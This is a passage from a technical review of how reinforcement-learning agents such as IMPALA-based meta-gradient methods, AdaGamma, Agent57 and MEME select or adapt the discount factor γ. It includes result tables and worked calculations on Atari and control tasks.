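Xu and colleagues started with IMPALA, an actor-critic that collects experience from many copies of a game at once. They trained a separate agent on each game for 200 million frames, about 39 days of play. They kept IMPALA's other settings and chose the outer loop's settings using six of the games. They used each stretch of play both to update the agent and to score an update made on other data, so the method needed no extra experience. It processed about 13,000 steps a second, compared with 20,000 for plain IMPALA. Population-based training would have multiplied the computation by the population size, which was 24 in earlier IMPALA work.

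They also tuned λ, which controls how soon the agent bootstraps. At λ = 1 it uses all the observed rewards in the stretch before adding the critic's estimate, and at λ = 0 it uses the critic's estimate after one step. The table gives median human-normalised scores for two ways of starting a test game. "Human starts" begin from a position taken from a person's play, and "no-op starts" begin with a random number of steps in which the agent does nothing. The column headings give the fixed γ for agents that do not tune it and γ′ for those that do.

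| What the outer loop tunes | Human starts, 0.99 | Human starts, 0.995 | No-op starts, 0.99 | No-op starts, 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (IMPALA) | 144.4% | 211.9% | 191.8% | 257.1% |
| λ | 156.6% | 214.2% | 185.5% | 246.5% |
| γ | 233.2% | 267.9% | 280.9% | 275.5% |
| γ and λ | 221.6% | 292.9% | 242.6% | 287.6% |

Tuning γ improved the median in all four columns, with the largest gains, 89 points each, in the 0.99 columns. But changing the fixed γ by hand from 0.99 to 0.995 had already raised IMPALA's median on human starts from 144.4% to 211.9%, about three quarters as large an increase. Compared with a fixed γ of 0.995, tuning added 56 points on human starts and only 18 on no-op starts.

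The best result, 292.9%, came from tuning both γ and λ. Compared with tuning γ alone, this raised scores in both 0.995 columns but lowered them in both 0.99 columns, by 38 points in one of them. The table omits the spread between training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues tried four hand-set values of γ′ to find a good one. On human starts, the median was 144.4% at 0.99, 211.9% at 0.995, 208.5% at 0.998 and 114.9% at 0.999. With no-op starts, the top values ranked in the same order, and 0.995 was clearly ahead. For this agent and this amount of training, a horizon of 200 steps (0.995) did best, and one of 1,000 steps (0.999) did worse than the original 100 (0.99). The agent of François-Lavet and colleagues had already got worse beyond 0.99.

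Each of the four hand-set values applied to every game, whereas the meta-gradient could tune γ separately for each game. The reviewer therefore asked for a comparison with the best fixed γ for each game, which would show whether changing γ during training improves on a well-chosen fixed value. The published table does not include this comparison. The reviewer also noted that the method clearly hurt performance on some games and wished for an analysis of why.

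Tuning γ helped only when the network received γ as an input. Without that input, tuning γ with γ′ = 0.995 gave a median of 183% on human starts, compared with 211.9% for a fixed γ and 267.9% for tuning with the input.

### Where γ went

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues plot the agent's score and γ over training for each game. One set of curves comes from agents that tuned only γ, with γ′ = 0.99, and the other from agents that tuned both γ and λ, with γ′ = 0.995. They use the curves to show that γ adapts, but they don't summarise where it ended up or report whether games with late rewards received longer horizons. One therefore can't tell from the scores whether the outer loop lengthened or shortened horizons.

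*A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zahavy, Xu and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, used meta-gradients to tune nearly every setting of IMPALA's learning rule, including the weights of its different parts. The outer score was the original IMPALA rule with γ′ = 0.995, plus a penalty on setting changes that altered the policy too abruptly. Each γ started at 0.99. On Atari, self-tuning together with the additions described below raised the median score from 243% to 364%.

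The stronger version of this agent has three heads, which are separate output layers on top of a shared network. Each head has its own policy, critic and γ. Only the main head plays the game, and the outer score measures only its performance. The two auxiliary heads learn from the same experience and affect the main head by changing the shared layers.

The main head's discount factor converged to 0.995, the value used in the outer score, while the auxiliary heads' discount factors kept changing and often fell to lower values. Zahavy and colleagues show this in one training run on *James Bond* and report the same pattern across games. They caution that these changes don't prove that tuning helped. The evidence that it helped is the higher score, which came from tuning many settings together.

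Their separate test of γ was less encouraging. When they tuned only γ and did not feed it to the network, the median fell from 243% to 240%. With γ as an input, an agent that tuned γ and λ reached 280.6%, close to the 2018 result. But adding the same input to the three-headed agent reduced its score from 364% to about 307%, and they left the input out of the final design.

### Selecting a horizon or copying one

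The meta-gradient moved the main head's γ from 0.99 to 0.995, doubling that head's effective horizon. The designers had already used 0.995 in the outer score, having chosen it by comparing four hand-set values. That comparison was also an outer loop, run by people, and it scored whole games without discounting. The meta-gradient then brought the main head's γ to the value people had selected, so this result is not independent evidence that longer horizons are better.

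There is a mathematical reason to expect this. The algorithm scores the agent after one small update. For a given update size, following the score's own gradient raises the score fastest, and an inner loop with γ = γ′ follows that gradient on average. Random noise matters little here because, in a single small update, it raises the score about as often as it lowers it. The advantages of a low γ early in training build up over thousands of updates, so with μ = 0 the meta-gradient hardly reflects them. In the toy chain, by contrast, the noise was large enough to affect the outcome of each update.

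The argument is only approximate, because changing γ also changes the size of the updates, and systematic errors in the critic do not average out as noise does. The Atari outer score relies heavily on the critic, since it combines 20 steps of observed reward with the critic's estimate of the rest. At γ′ = 0.995, about 90% of the weight on future rewards lies beyond those 20 steps. A distorted estimate can therefore push γ away from γ′ for no good reason, as happens when the inner and outer loops share a critic.

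However, the agents with γ′ = 0.99 scored 233.2%, while IMPALA with γ fixed at 0.99 scored 144.4%. They also beat the agent with γ fixed at 0.995. The method must have done more than copy γ′, because copying alone should have given about the same score as fixing γ at 0.99. Perhaps γ took different values in different games, or passed through useful values as it moved toward γ′.

The reviewer proposed another explanation. A network that receives γ as an input has to learn about at least two horizons, the inner loop's and the outer score's, and learning to predict several things at once often improves a network. The results fit this idea, since tuning γ brought no gain in either group's experiments when the network did not receive γ as an input. They don't prove it, because removing the input also leaves the critic with outdated values whenever γ changes. The deciding test would keep γ fixed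 and still have the network learn a second horizon. Xu and colleagues responded with an experiment on learning several tasks and further results on fixed values of γ, which together satisfied the reviewer enough to recommend acceptance. The paper does not report the experiment on several tasks.

The auxiliary heads give better evidence that the outer loop really selects discount factors. They do not choose the agent's actions, so the outer loop tunes them only for how their learning affects the shared network, not for how well their own policies perform under γ′. This tuning often shortened their horizons. It is unclear why shorter horizons would help the shared layers, though predictions over shorter horizons may be easier to learn.

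The choice of γ′ still mattered in the self-tuning agent. Zahavy and colleagues varied it on five games and found that lower values reduced scores on *James Bond* and *Chopper Command* for both plain IMPALA and their own agent, though their agent's scores fell less. Varying the starting value of γ between 0.99 and 0.999 made little difference, as one would expect if the outer score moves γ to the same value from either starting point. They describe the dependence on the outer score's settings as a problem for future work.

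A higher γ′ would not be an easy fix, because scoring the distant future after 20 steps of play requires a good critic for very long horizons, and Xu and colleagues' agents did poorly when γ was fixed at 0.999. They mention that the outer score could cover a longer horizon than the original task, perhaps many episodes. The reviewer called using the best fixed γ as γ′ sensible but somewhat arbitrary, since the γ that works best when fixed may not be the best choice for scoring an agent whose γ adapts.

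### From tuning γ to learning the whole objective

Later systems let the outer loop change more. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*, Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues (2020) introduced FRODO, which replaces the discounted return with the output of a second neural network. This network takes a stretch of play as input and outputs a target for the agent's value estimates. The outer loop trains it by meta-gradient, over five agent updates at a time.

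In a small game called Catch, an agent moves a paddle to catch a falling pellet and gets its only reward when the pellet lands. FRODO's inner loop trained on three steps at a time, while the outer score used the return of the complete game. The agent learned to play perfectly, which it could not have done by looking only three steps ahead. Training on the complete return had led the second network to develop its own form of bootstrapping, so the agent could learn far-sighted behaviour from short samples.

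On Atari, FRODO's outer score was a standard IMPALA loss with a fixed discount factor. The paper's list of settings doesn't include its value. The second network also received the discount factor as an input, and an extra term in the outer score encouraged that network's outputs to agree over time, as discounted returns do. Removing that term lowered scores and made learning less stable. FRODO learned more slowly than IMPALA at first but overtook it within 16 billion frames, 80 times as many as in the 2018 experiments. Its learned targets differed clearly from IMPALA's on seven of the eight games examined, all except *Pong*.

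*Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues, 2021) addressed the short interval over which the outer loop judges its settings. It kept the three-headed self-tuning agent, with its adjustable discount factors, but changed how the outer loop scores an update. After the update, the algorithm trains a copy of the agent for a few more steps, then adjusts the settings so that the single update would have brought the agent closer to where the copy ended up. The outer loop can therefore account for effects that take several updates to appear.

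With one extra step, the median Atari score rose from about 350% to 500%, and to 520% when the algorithm compared values as well as policies. With four extra steps and a slightly different limit on update size, the score reached about 610%. Flennerhag and colleagues attribute roughly 30% of the total improvement to looking further ahead and the rest to better-behaved gradients. Four updates are still very few in a run of tens of thousands, so the method largely misses benefits of a particular γ that take longer to appear.

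This method also still uses a discount factor chosen by the designers. The copy takes its last step with the original IMPALA loss, which has a fixed γ. When Flennerhag and colleagues trained the copy only with the self-tuned settings, the outer loop could fail badly, because nothing outside the agent then defined improvement.

Other researchers have looked for a learning rule that works across many tasks. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues used an outer loop to learn both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions. The resulting rule used an alternative to the value function and achieved non-trivial scores on Atari despite being trained only on toy problems. In the project presented in Google DeepMind's *disco rl* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues extended the search to much larger agents and more complex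 games.

In that project, the outer loop follows many agents from the start of training until it replaces them. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller system that uses the same procedure, each agent in the original learned for 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps. *GREMLIN* itself gives each agent between 100,000 and 1 million steps, mainly to save compute. A rule that must work at every stage of training cannot rely on one γ that suits only early or late training, and it may have no single γ at all.

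## A critic error that makes meta-gradients lower the discount factor

In the Atari experiments, most of the outer score came from the critic's estimate of later rewards. The outer score should use values discounted by γ′, but the inner loop trains the critic with γ. *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* (Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre, 2022) showed that this mismatch can reverse the meta-gradient, so that γ falls when it should rise.

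### How the error arises

Let v(s; γ) be the value of state s under the discount factor γ. Suppose action a in state s earns reward r and leads to state s′. In its simplest form, with one observed reward, the outer score should change the policy in the direction

(r + γ′v(s′; γ′)) ∇log π(a|s)

The self-tuning methods use this instead:

(r + γ′v(s′; γ)) ∇log π(a|s)

In a game that gives 1 point at every step, each state is worth 20 at γ = 0.95 and 100 at γ = 0.99. If the inner loop uses 0.95 and γ′ is 0.99, the outer score counts future rewards at a fifth of their correct value but counts the immediate reward r in full.

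This can change which action scores best. Suppose action A gives 30 points immediately and nothing afterwards, while action B gives nothing immediately and then 1 point at every step. With a correct critic, B would score 0.99 × 100 = 99, but with the inner loop's critic it scores 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, which is less than A. Raising γ would favor B, the only action with later rewards, so the meta-gradient lowers γ. The critic then learns even smaller values, which lowers B's score further. If γ had started above about 0.967, B would have scored more than 30, and the meta-gradient would have raised γ despite the error.

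The error can also hold γ in place. Take the earlier choice between 1 point after 10 steps and 3 points after 100, for an agent that still picks each option half the time. At any γ below about 0.988, the inner loop's critic assigns the early reward a higher value, so the meta-gradient moves γ in the direction that strengthens the agent's preference for it. Raising γ increases the early reward's discounted value more than the late reward's when γ is below 0.963, and less when γ is above it. The meta-gradient therefore raises γ below 0.963 and lowers it between 0.963 and about 0.988, so γ settles at 0.963, a horizon of 27 steps. With the right critic, γ would rise from any starting point above 0.963.

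Observing more rewards before using the critic reduces the error. The Atari agents observed up to 20. In the game that gives 1 point per step, 20 observed rewards contribute 18.2 to the outer score and the critic contributes 16.4. The sum is 34.6, which is still only about a third of the correct total of 100.

Bonnet and colleagues explain the downward push by noting that values under γ are lower than values under γ′, which is true for positive rewards but reversed for negative ones. The formulas suggest that the error still lowers γ when rewards are negative, because it shrinks later losses as well as later gains. This is reasoning, not an experimental result. Suppose A now loses 30 points at once, while B loses 1 point at every later step. The right critic values B at −99, but the inner loop's critic values it at −19.8, so B wrongly looks better than A. A higher γ would give B's later losses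 more weight and favour A, so the meta-gradient lowers γ.

### A second critic

Bonnet and colleagues fix the error by adding a second critic output that learns values under γ′ and using it in the outer score. This output takes its input from the network's shared layers, but training it does not change them. Any improvement therefore cannot come from training the shared layers on a second horizon, which is how the reviewer had proposed to explain Xu and colleagues' gains.

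Subtracting the average advantage is a simpler correction, but it does not work. The advantage, which practical algorithms use, is the return minus the critic's estimate for the current state, and it should average zero over the agent's actions. With the mismatched critic in the game that gives 1 point per step, it averages 1 + 0.99 × 20 − 20 = 0.8. Many programs subtract the average advantage of each batch of data, which would bring this average to zero. When Bonnet and colleagues tried it, in one run per task, the advantages were centred on zero but the meta-gradient was still biased. Subtracting the same number from every action's advantage does not change their order, so A would still rank above B.

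### Discounting Chain and Snake

Discounting Chain is a toy problem in which the first action has a long-delayed effect, so an agent can learn to choose well only if γ is high enough. Bonnet and colleagues started γ at 0.95, allowed it to range from 0.9 to 1, and set γ′ to 1. They gave the agents the exact value function for each γ, so the critic's only error was that it used γ instead of γ′. The outer score was calculated from one observed reward and the critic's value for all later rewards. With γ′ = 1, a reward 100 steps away should count in full, but a critic using γ = 0.95 gives it only 0.6% of that weight.

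They tested the ordinary meta-gradient and Flennerhag and colleagues' version, which has the same fault because the copy's last step uses the outer score. Over ten random seeds, neither method raised γ with the standard critic, and both settled on the short-sighted policy. With the second critic, both raised γ and solved the task.

The other test was Snake on a 6 × 6 grid, where a growing snake collects apples and dies if it runs into its own body, so the agent has to plan well ahead to leave itself room. Bonnet and colleagues tested only the ordinary meta-gradient here, again with ten seeds and γ′ = 1, and the agents had to learn their critics. γ started at 0.8, a horizon of five steps. Agents reached the maximum return with or without the second critic, but γ rose faster and the agents learned more quickly when they had it.

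The number of observed rewards may explain why the error stopped learning in Discounting Chain but only slowed it in Snake. In Snake, the outer score could include five observed rewards at full weight. If each step gave a reward of 1, these would add 5 to a critic value of 5, so the outer score would cover about twice the inner loop's horizon. In Discounting Chain, one observed reward plus a critic value of 20 gives 21, compared with 20 for the inner loop, a difference too small for the meta-gradient to raise γ much. The tasks also differ in other ways, and Bonnet and colleagues did not test this explanation by varying the number of observed rewards.

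The tests used low starting values to accentuate the error, so they show that the error can stop an agent from learning, but they don't measure how often this happens under ordinary settings.

### Whether the error affected the Atari agents

Bonnet and colleagues did not run their method on Atari. They note that Flennerhag and colleagues' agent scored below the human reference on *Bowling*, *Solaris* and *Skiing*, which have delayed rewards, and suggest that a corrected critic might help. However, agents can also fail at these games for other reasons.

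They also write that the learned γ is typically lower than γ′. In the self-tuning agent of Zahavy and colleagues, this was true of the main head at the start of training, but its γ then rose from 0.99 to 0.995, the value of γ′. Once the two are equal, the standard critic is correct and the error disappears. The auxiliary heads' discount factors did end up lower than γ′, but the outer score doesn't use those heads' critics, so the low discount factors could not distort it in this way.

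At the start, the self-tuning agent's error was large. With 1 point per step and 20 observed rewards, its outer score would have been about 110 instead of 200. There are three likely reasons why γ rose anyway. First, it started close to γ′. Second, the 20 observed rewards gave the outer score a slightly longer horizon than the inner loop. Third, the outer score contained a term for how well the updated critic predicts returns under γ′. If γ is below γ′, the critic's values are too close to zero to match those returns, and raising γ narrows the gap whether rewards are positive or negative. In both their tests, Bonnet and colleagues left out this term, which could have counteracted the error.

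Starting values above γ′, at which the critic would have overvalued the future, also made little difference to the scores. Zahavy and colleagues tried no starting value below 0.99, where the Discounting Chain results suggest the danger is greatest. Xu and colleagues' 2018 agents are harder to judge, because their outer score had no such term for the critic but their network could in principle supply values under γ′.

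### AdaGamma and the collapse to a low discount factor

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) faced a related problem in *AdaGamma*, where they trained a small neural network to choose a separate γ for each state. If this network is trained to minimise the critic's squared error, (r + γ(s)v(s′) − v(s))², it can reduce the error by making the target, r + γ(s)v(s′), depend less on the future.

For example, suppose a step gives no reward and leads with equal chance to a state with value 100 or one with value 0. At γ = 0.98, the current state has value 49. The targets are 100γ(s) and 0, and their average distance from 49 is smallest when γ(s) = 0.49. This low γ(s) only reduces the effect of chance on the target and does not mean that the future matters less in this state.

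AdaGamma replaces this objective with one that Wang and colleagues call return consistency. It minimises

(r + γ(s)v(s′) − G)²

where G is a return over several steps, usually five, computed with a separate reference discount factor. The network cannot change G by changing γ(s). In the example, G is 98 after the good outcome and 0 after the bad one, so the best γ(s) is 0.98. Lowering it no longer helps, because G varies with the outcome too.

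Wang and colleagues tested this on SafetyPointGoal1, a task in which a simulated robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), an actor-critic method that also rewards variety in the agent's actions. γ(s) could range from 0.9 to 0.999, and the reference discount factor stayed fixed. Over five seeds, the squared-error objective produced nearly the same γ in every state, averaging 0.911. With return consistency, γ averaged 0.971 and varied about 15 times as much between states.

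AdaGamma also penalises extreme or widely varying discount factors, but its return-consistency objective prevented a collapse to low γ on this task even without those penalties. With the penalties removed, return consistency gave about the same results as before, while the squared-error objective drove γ to 0.9 in every state tested. The collapse reduced the return only slightly here, to 26.4 compared with 27.2, but it can do much more harm elsewhere. In another squared-error method, which tested γ on held-out data, γ also fell to 0.9. That method scored 616 on Humanoid, a simulated walking task, where a fixed γ of 0.99 scored 5,371.

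The main comparison used SAC with five seeds per setting. The table gives average rewards with standard deviations. "Best other fixed γ" is the highest-scoring alternative that Wang and colleagues tried.

| Task | γ fixed at 0.99 | Best other fixed γ | AdaGamma | Average learned γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyPointGoal1 | 27.8 ± 0.9 | 28.0 ± 1.1 (γ = 0.98) | 28.3 ± 1.1 | 0.9989 |
| Humanoid | 5,371 ± 11 | 6,346 ± 15 (γ = 0.98) | 6,908 ± 22 | 0.9860 |
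| Ant | 3,101 ± 748 | 3,779 ± 645 (γ = 0.975) | 4,130 ± 1,155 | 0.9733 |

AdaGamma beat γ = 0.99 on all three tasks, but a better fixed value achieved about two thirds of the same gain on Humanoid and on Ant, a four-legged walking task. The remaining gain is clear on Humanoid but small on Ant compared with the spread between runs. On SafetyPointGoal1, the rewards hardly differ. AdaGamma did reduce the robot's average penalty for unsafe behaviour from 53 to 29, but this also varied widely between runs.

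Wang and colleagues credit the improvement to choosing γ separately for each state. Xu and colleagues had seen no significant benefit from this in early Atari tests, and some of AdaGamma's results make the explanation uncertain. On SafetyPointGoal1, the average learned γ was 0.9989 and the upper limit was 0.999, so γ must have varied very little between states. With PPO on Ant, the average equalled the limit to four decimal places, yet AdaGamma scored 1,172, compared with 1,034 for a fixed γ of 0.999. Differences between states at the end of training can't explain that gap, so it must come from earlier in training or from chance.

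Wang and colleagues, some of whom work for the retailer JD.com, also tested AdaGamma on about a million users of JD Logistics. For four weeks, half the users received coupons chosen by AdaGamma with SAC, and the other half received coupons chosen by standard SAC. Orders per user grew more with AdaGamma, although both systems gave away nearly the same share of sales in coupons. This is good evidence that the method can be useful in practice, but it doesn't show whether the gain came from varying γ between states or from a better average γ.

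Return consistency is also weak evidence of which horizon is best, because it does not measure how well the agent performs. If the critic is accurate under the reference discount factor, the best-fitting γ(s) is that factor in every state. In the main experiments, the reference also moved towards the average γ that the network had learned, so each followed the other. On SafetyPointGoal1, the average γ was 0.971 (a horizon of about 34 steps) with a fixed reference and 0.9989 (about 900 steps) with a moving one, though the experiment with the moving reference also trained for longer.

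Some learned horizons rose from their starting value of 50 steps and others fell. With SAC, the average γ corresponds to a horizon of about 900 steps on SafetyPointGoal1, 71 on Humanoid and 37 on Ant. With PPO, it corresponds to 1,000 steps on Ant, 27 times as long as with SAC. The learning method and the limits on γ therefore affected the learned horizon at least as much as the task did.

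## Agent57, which picks a discount factor for each game and stage of training

Meta-gradient methods evaluate a discount factor after one or a few updates, using an outer score that itself discounts later rewards. Agent57 plays whole games with each discount factor and compares the undiscounted scores. However, it can only choose from values its designers fixed before training.

### Thirty-two policies with paired settings

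Badia and colleagues built Agent57 on an earlier agent called Never Give Up, which adds a novelty reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The novelty reward is high when the screen differs from those the agent has already met in the same episode, and it shrinks over training as the game becomes familiar. The total reward at each step is

game reward + w × novelty reward

where w is the exploration weight. Agent57 learns 32 policies at once, each with its own w and γ. At one end of the list is a policy with w = 0 and γ = 0.9999, which pursues only points and has a horizon of 10,000 steps. At the other end is a policy with w = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, a horizon of 100 steps. In between, γ falls as w rises. Seven of the policies have a γ above 0.997 (333 steps), and the other 25 have values from 0.99 to 0.997.

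The designers paired the settings this way because novelty rewards arrive at almost every step, while points can be rare and delayed. All 32 policies share the same networks, which receive the policy's number as an input, much as Xu and colleagues' network received γ.

### How the bandit chooses

During training, 256 copies of the agent play at the same time. Before each game, each copy uses a bandit to choose one of the 32 policies, which it keeps until the game ends. A bandit is a rule for choosing repeatedly among options whose rewards are unknown. This one favours policies that have earned high rewards but keeps trying the others.

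It first tries every policy once. After that, it picks a policy at random half the time, and otherwise picks the one with the highest value of

m + 1/√n

Here m is the policy's average score over its recent games, and n is the number of those games. The bonus 1/√n is larger for policies with few recent games, because their averages are less certain. "Recent" means the copy's last 160 games according to the paper's main text, or 90 according to its list of settings. Older scores drop out because they no longer show how well a policy plays after the agent has learned more.

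Suppose that in a low-scoring game, three policies have the following invented results and the other 29 have lower totals.

| γ of the policy | Recent games | Average score | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 64 | 20.0 | 0.125 | 20.125 |
| 0.997 | 16 | 20.1 | 0.25 | 20.35 |
| 0.9999 | 4 | 19.9 | 0.5 | 20.4 |

The formula picks γ = 0.9999, even though that policy has the lowest average of the three, because four games are little evidence of how well it scores. If the policy scores only 17 in its next game, its average falls to 19.3 and its total to about 19.8. The formula then picks γ = 0.997 the next time the copy uses it.

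The bonus is never more than one point. Unless the program rescales the scores first, the bonus makes almost no difference in a game with scores in the thousands, and nearly all the exploration comes from the random picks. Over the last 160 games, these picks give each policy only 2.5 games on average, so the bandit often compares policies using very few results.

The random picks also keep training policies that learn slowly. Each game trains only the policy that played it, so a bandit that always picked the policy with the best current scores would leave the others untrained. In Agent57, every policy plays at least one game in 64 on average, and the bandit can switch to a policy with a long horizon once its scores catch up, whereas a meta-gradient agent with a single γ has no alternative to switch to.

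A separate copy of the agent measures its progress. The copy has its own bandit, which uses results from the last 3,600 episodes and picks a policy at random only 1% of the time. For the reported scores, the copy uses the policy with the highest average return.

### Which policies it chose

Badia and colleagues plot the policy this copy chose over training for several games. In *Gravitar*, *Crazy Climber*, *Beam Rider* and *James Bond*, it first chose exploratory policies with a low γ and later less exploratory ones with a higher γ. In *Skiing*, it settled on a high γ as soon as the agent began to learn. In *Hero*, it generally chose a low γ and a high exploration weight throughout.

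The four games in which Agent57 moved from a low γ to a high one fit the theory that the best γ rises as an agent gathers experience, and no one set the schedule by hand. But even Agent57's lowest γ gives a horizon of 100 steps, which is where the rising schedule of François-Lavet and colleagues ended. Agent57 could not have chosen a shorter horizon even if one would have worked better.

A more serious problem for this reading is that the list pairs higher values of γ with lower exploration weights. An agent that has already explored a game has good reason to stop looking for novelty, so the bandit could have moved to longer horizons even if γ made no difference to the score.

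The exploration weight can completely change an agent's behaviour. In one small test, an agent in an empty room earns a point for stepping on a coin, which ends the episode. A policy that seeks points goes straight to the coin, while one that seeks novelty avoids it and visits the rest of the room. The test does not help identify the best γ.

The pairing matters less at the top of the list, where the exploration weights are close to zero, so choosing between discount factors of 0.997 and 0.9999 changes little besides the horizon.

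### Choosing γ without the exploration weight

Badia and colleagues also tested the choice of γ on R2D2, the agent on which Never Give Up was based. R2D2 has no novelty reward, so they gave it a family of policies that differed only in γ, with the same kind of bandit to choose among them. Across all 57 games, the bandit raised R2D2's median human-normalised score from 1,458% to 2,358%, which is higher than Agent57's 1,933%. The number of games above the human reference rose from 52 to 54. The remaining three, *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Private Eye*, are all hard to explore.

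*James Bond* provides the clearest evidence that the bandit selected a longer horizon. R2D2 with a fixed γ learned to finish the game with about 30,000 points, but with the bandit it learned to delay the end of the game and keep collecting rewards, scoring about 140,000. Badia and colleagues report that the bandit achieved this by choosing policies with very high discount factors. No exploration weight was involved, so the bandit must have been choosing γ.

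On *Hero*, by contrast, Agent57 averaged 114,736 points, compared with 49,340 for R2D2 with the bandit and 54,968 for R2D2 with a fixed γ. Being able to choose γ did not help R2D2, so Agent57 probably selected a low γ in this game because it was paired with more exploration. However, Agent57's scores on *Hero* varied widely between runs.

The next table gives human-normalised scores for the ten games of the challenging set, calculated from the published average scores and each capped at 100%. "NGU" is Never Give Up improved with separate networks for points and novelty. Agent57 differs from this version only in adding the bandit and changing the length of the training sequences.

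| Game | R2D2, usual fixed γ | R2D2, γ = 0.9999 | R2D2 with bandit | NGU without bandit | NGU with bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 48% | 35% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Pitfall! | 3% | 3% | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Private Eye | 50% | 32% | 58% | 92% | 100% |
| Skiing | 20% | 98% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Solaris | 48% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Each of the other five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
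| **Average of ten** | **67%** | **77%** | **83%** | **89%** | **100%** |

The bandit raised R2D2's average by 16 points on this calculation, and by close to 20 on Badia and colleagues' calculation. Fixing γ at 0.9999 alone gave 10 of the 16 points. The remaining gain came from *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where scores differed a lot between the three runs.

The cap also obscures how much a very high fixed γ can lower scores. On *Solaris*, R2D2 scored 14,815 with γ = 0.9999 and 67,306 with the bandit, both above the human reference of 12,327. The length of the training sequences also matters on this game, since doubling it from 80 to 160 steps raised the score of R2D2 with its usual γ from 6,566 to 52,501. Badia and colleagues report that R2D2 became very unstable when they used a γ of 0.9999 for every game. With the bandit, they could include such a high value without always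 using it.

For Never Give Up, nearly all of the gain came from *Skiing*. The original agent's highest discount factor was lower than Agent57's, and this, rather than the lack of a bandit, may be why it failed on *Skiing*.

### Why *Skiing* needs such a long horizon

The score in *Skiing* is the negative of the run's total time in hundredths of a second. The total includes a five-second penalty for each missed gate, which the game adds at the end of the run. Wang and Ueda (2021) report in *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* that a nearly perfect run takes about 500 steps and a random one about 1,300.

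A penalty 500 steps away keeps 0.7% of its weight at γ = 0.99, 22% at γ = 0.997 and 95% at γ = 0.9999. An agent with a low γ therefore has little reason to steer through the first gates.

Wang and Ueda describe a second difficulty. An agent that expects a penalty at the finish can improve its discounted return by skiing slowly to delay the penalty. The longer run then requires an even higher γ.

A short calculation shows how high γ has to be. Wang and Ueda describe the time as a small penalty at every step, which can be set to 1. A missed gate then adds a penalty of 75, the number of steps in five seconds. An agent about to finish with k missed gates can take a penalty of 75k now, or wait one step and take a discounted total of 1 + γ × 75k. Waiting gives the smaller total whenever k is greater than 1/(75(1 − γ)), which is the effective horizon divided by 75.

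| γ | Effective horizon in steps | Missed gates that make waiting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 or more |
| 0.997 | 333 | 5 or more |
| 0.9998 | 5,000 | 67 or more |

A random player's average score and run length imply that it misses about 17 gates. A beginner that misses this many gains from finishing only if its horizon exceeds about 1,300 steps, more than twice the length of a good run. If all the negative reward comes at the end, as Badia and colleagues describe, the beginner has even more reason to delay finishing. The agent therefore needs a long horizon most at the start of training, when it still skis badly. This is the opposite of the usual argument for starting with a low γ, and it fits the bandit's early choice of a high one.

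Badia and colleagues write that R2D2 with γ fixed at 0.9999 surpasses the human reference on *Skiing*, but in their table of scores it averages −4,596, slightly below the human's −4,337. The spread between runs was about 600, so some runs may have passed the human reference. With the bandit, R2D2 averaged −3,851 and Agent57 −4,203.

*Skiing* was also the last game on which Agent57 passed the human reference, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play. Badia and colleagues attribute the delay to the high γ, which makes returns vary more and so requires more data.

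### A better score with one well-chosen γ

Wang and Ueda scored −3,697 on *Skiing* with less than 0.1% of Agent57's computation and a single γ of about 0.9998. Their agent, C-DQN, is a version of DQN designed to stay stable at high discount factors. DQN measures its errors against an older copy of its own network, and its estimates can diverge when it updates the copy. For each step of experience, C-DQN computes the error against both the old copy and the current network, and trains on the larger error. Wang and Ueda prove that, on a fixed set of data, this keeps the lowest achievable loss from rising when C-DQN updates the copy.

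A long horizon was not enough without a learning method that remained stable with it. Ordinary DQN with the same settings and the same γ scored −29,751, about the penalty for 4,500 steps of slow skiing.

Wang and Ueda set γ with a simple procedure rather than an outer loop that compared scores. The procedure estimates how often rewards appear in a game and sets γ between 0.99 and 0.9998 accordingly. For *Skiing*, they adjusted its settings until it gave about 0.9998. They say this makes the comparison with Agent57 unfair, because they tuned γ in favour of this game while Agent57 chose its own by a general method. C-DQN scored far below Agent57 on the three other difficult games they tested, *Tennis*, *Private Eye* and *Venture*.

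The C-DQN result supports the bandit's choice on *Skiing*, because people who analysed the game arrived at a similar horizon. It also shows that the game required only a small fraction of the computation Agent57 used. The bandit is useful when no one has analysed the game beforehand.

### A faster successor with a different list

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEME, an agent that passed the human reference on all 57 games within 390 million frames, about 75 days of play. Agent57 had needed 200 times as many. On *Skiing*, MEME needed 721 times fewer frames than Agent57.

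MEME kept the pairs of discount factors and exploration weights, and a bandit still chose among them by the undiscounted score of each game. Kapturowski and colleagues cut the number of policies from 32 to 16 and changed the range of γ to 0.97–0.9997. This reduced the shortest and longest horizons to about a third of their previous lengths, or 33 and 3,333 steps. But the new values were spread evenly, with each horizon about 36% longer than the last, so half the policies had horizons longer than 333 steps, compared with fewer than a quarter in Agent57.

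The longest horizon on MEME's list was still enough for *Skiing*, which suggests that Agent57 did not need a horizon of 10,000 steps there. However, Kapturowski and colleagues tuned MEME's settings on eight games that included *Skiing*, so they had seen results on that game when they chose the list.

MEME's bandit gradually reduces the weight of old scores instead of dropping them after a fixed number of games. The agent also trains all 16 policies on every game, whichever policy played it. A policy with a long horizon can then improve without being chosen, so an early preference for short horizons holds it back less. Kapturowski and colleagues found that the bandit's own settings did not seem very important, and they suspect this shared training is why.

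Most of the speed-up came from other changes. In tests that removed one part of MEME at a time, performance fell most when MEME went back to using an older copy of the network for value estimates, without a limit on how far those estimates could move. With the limit in place, MEME could safely use its newest estimates, so information about rewards reached earlier states sooner.

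## Simulated soccer, where a population evolves its discount factors

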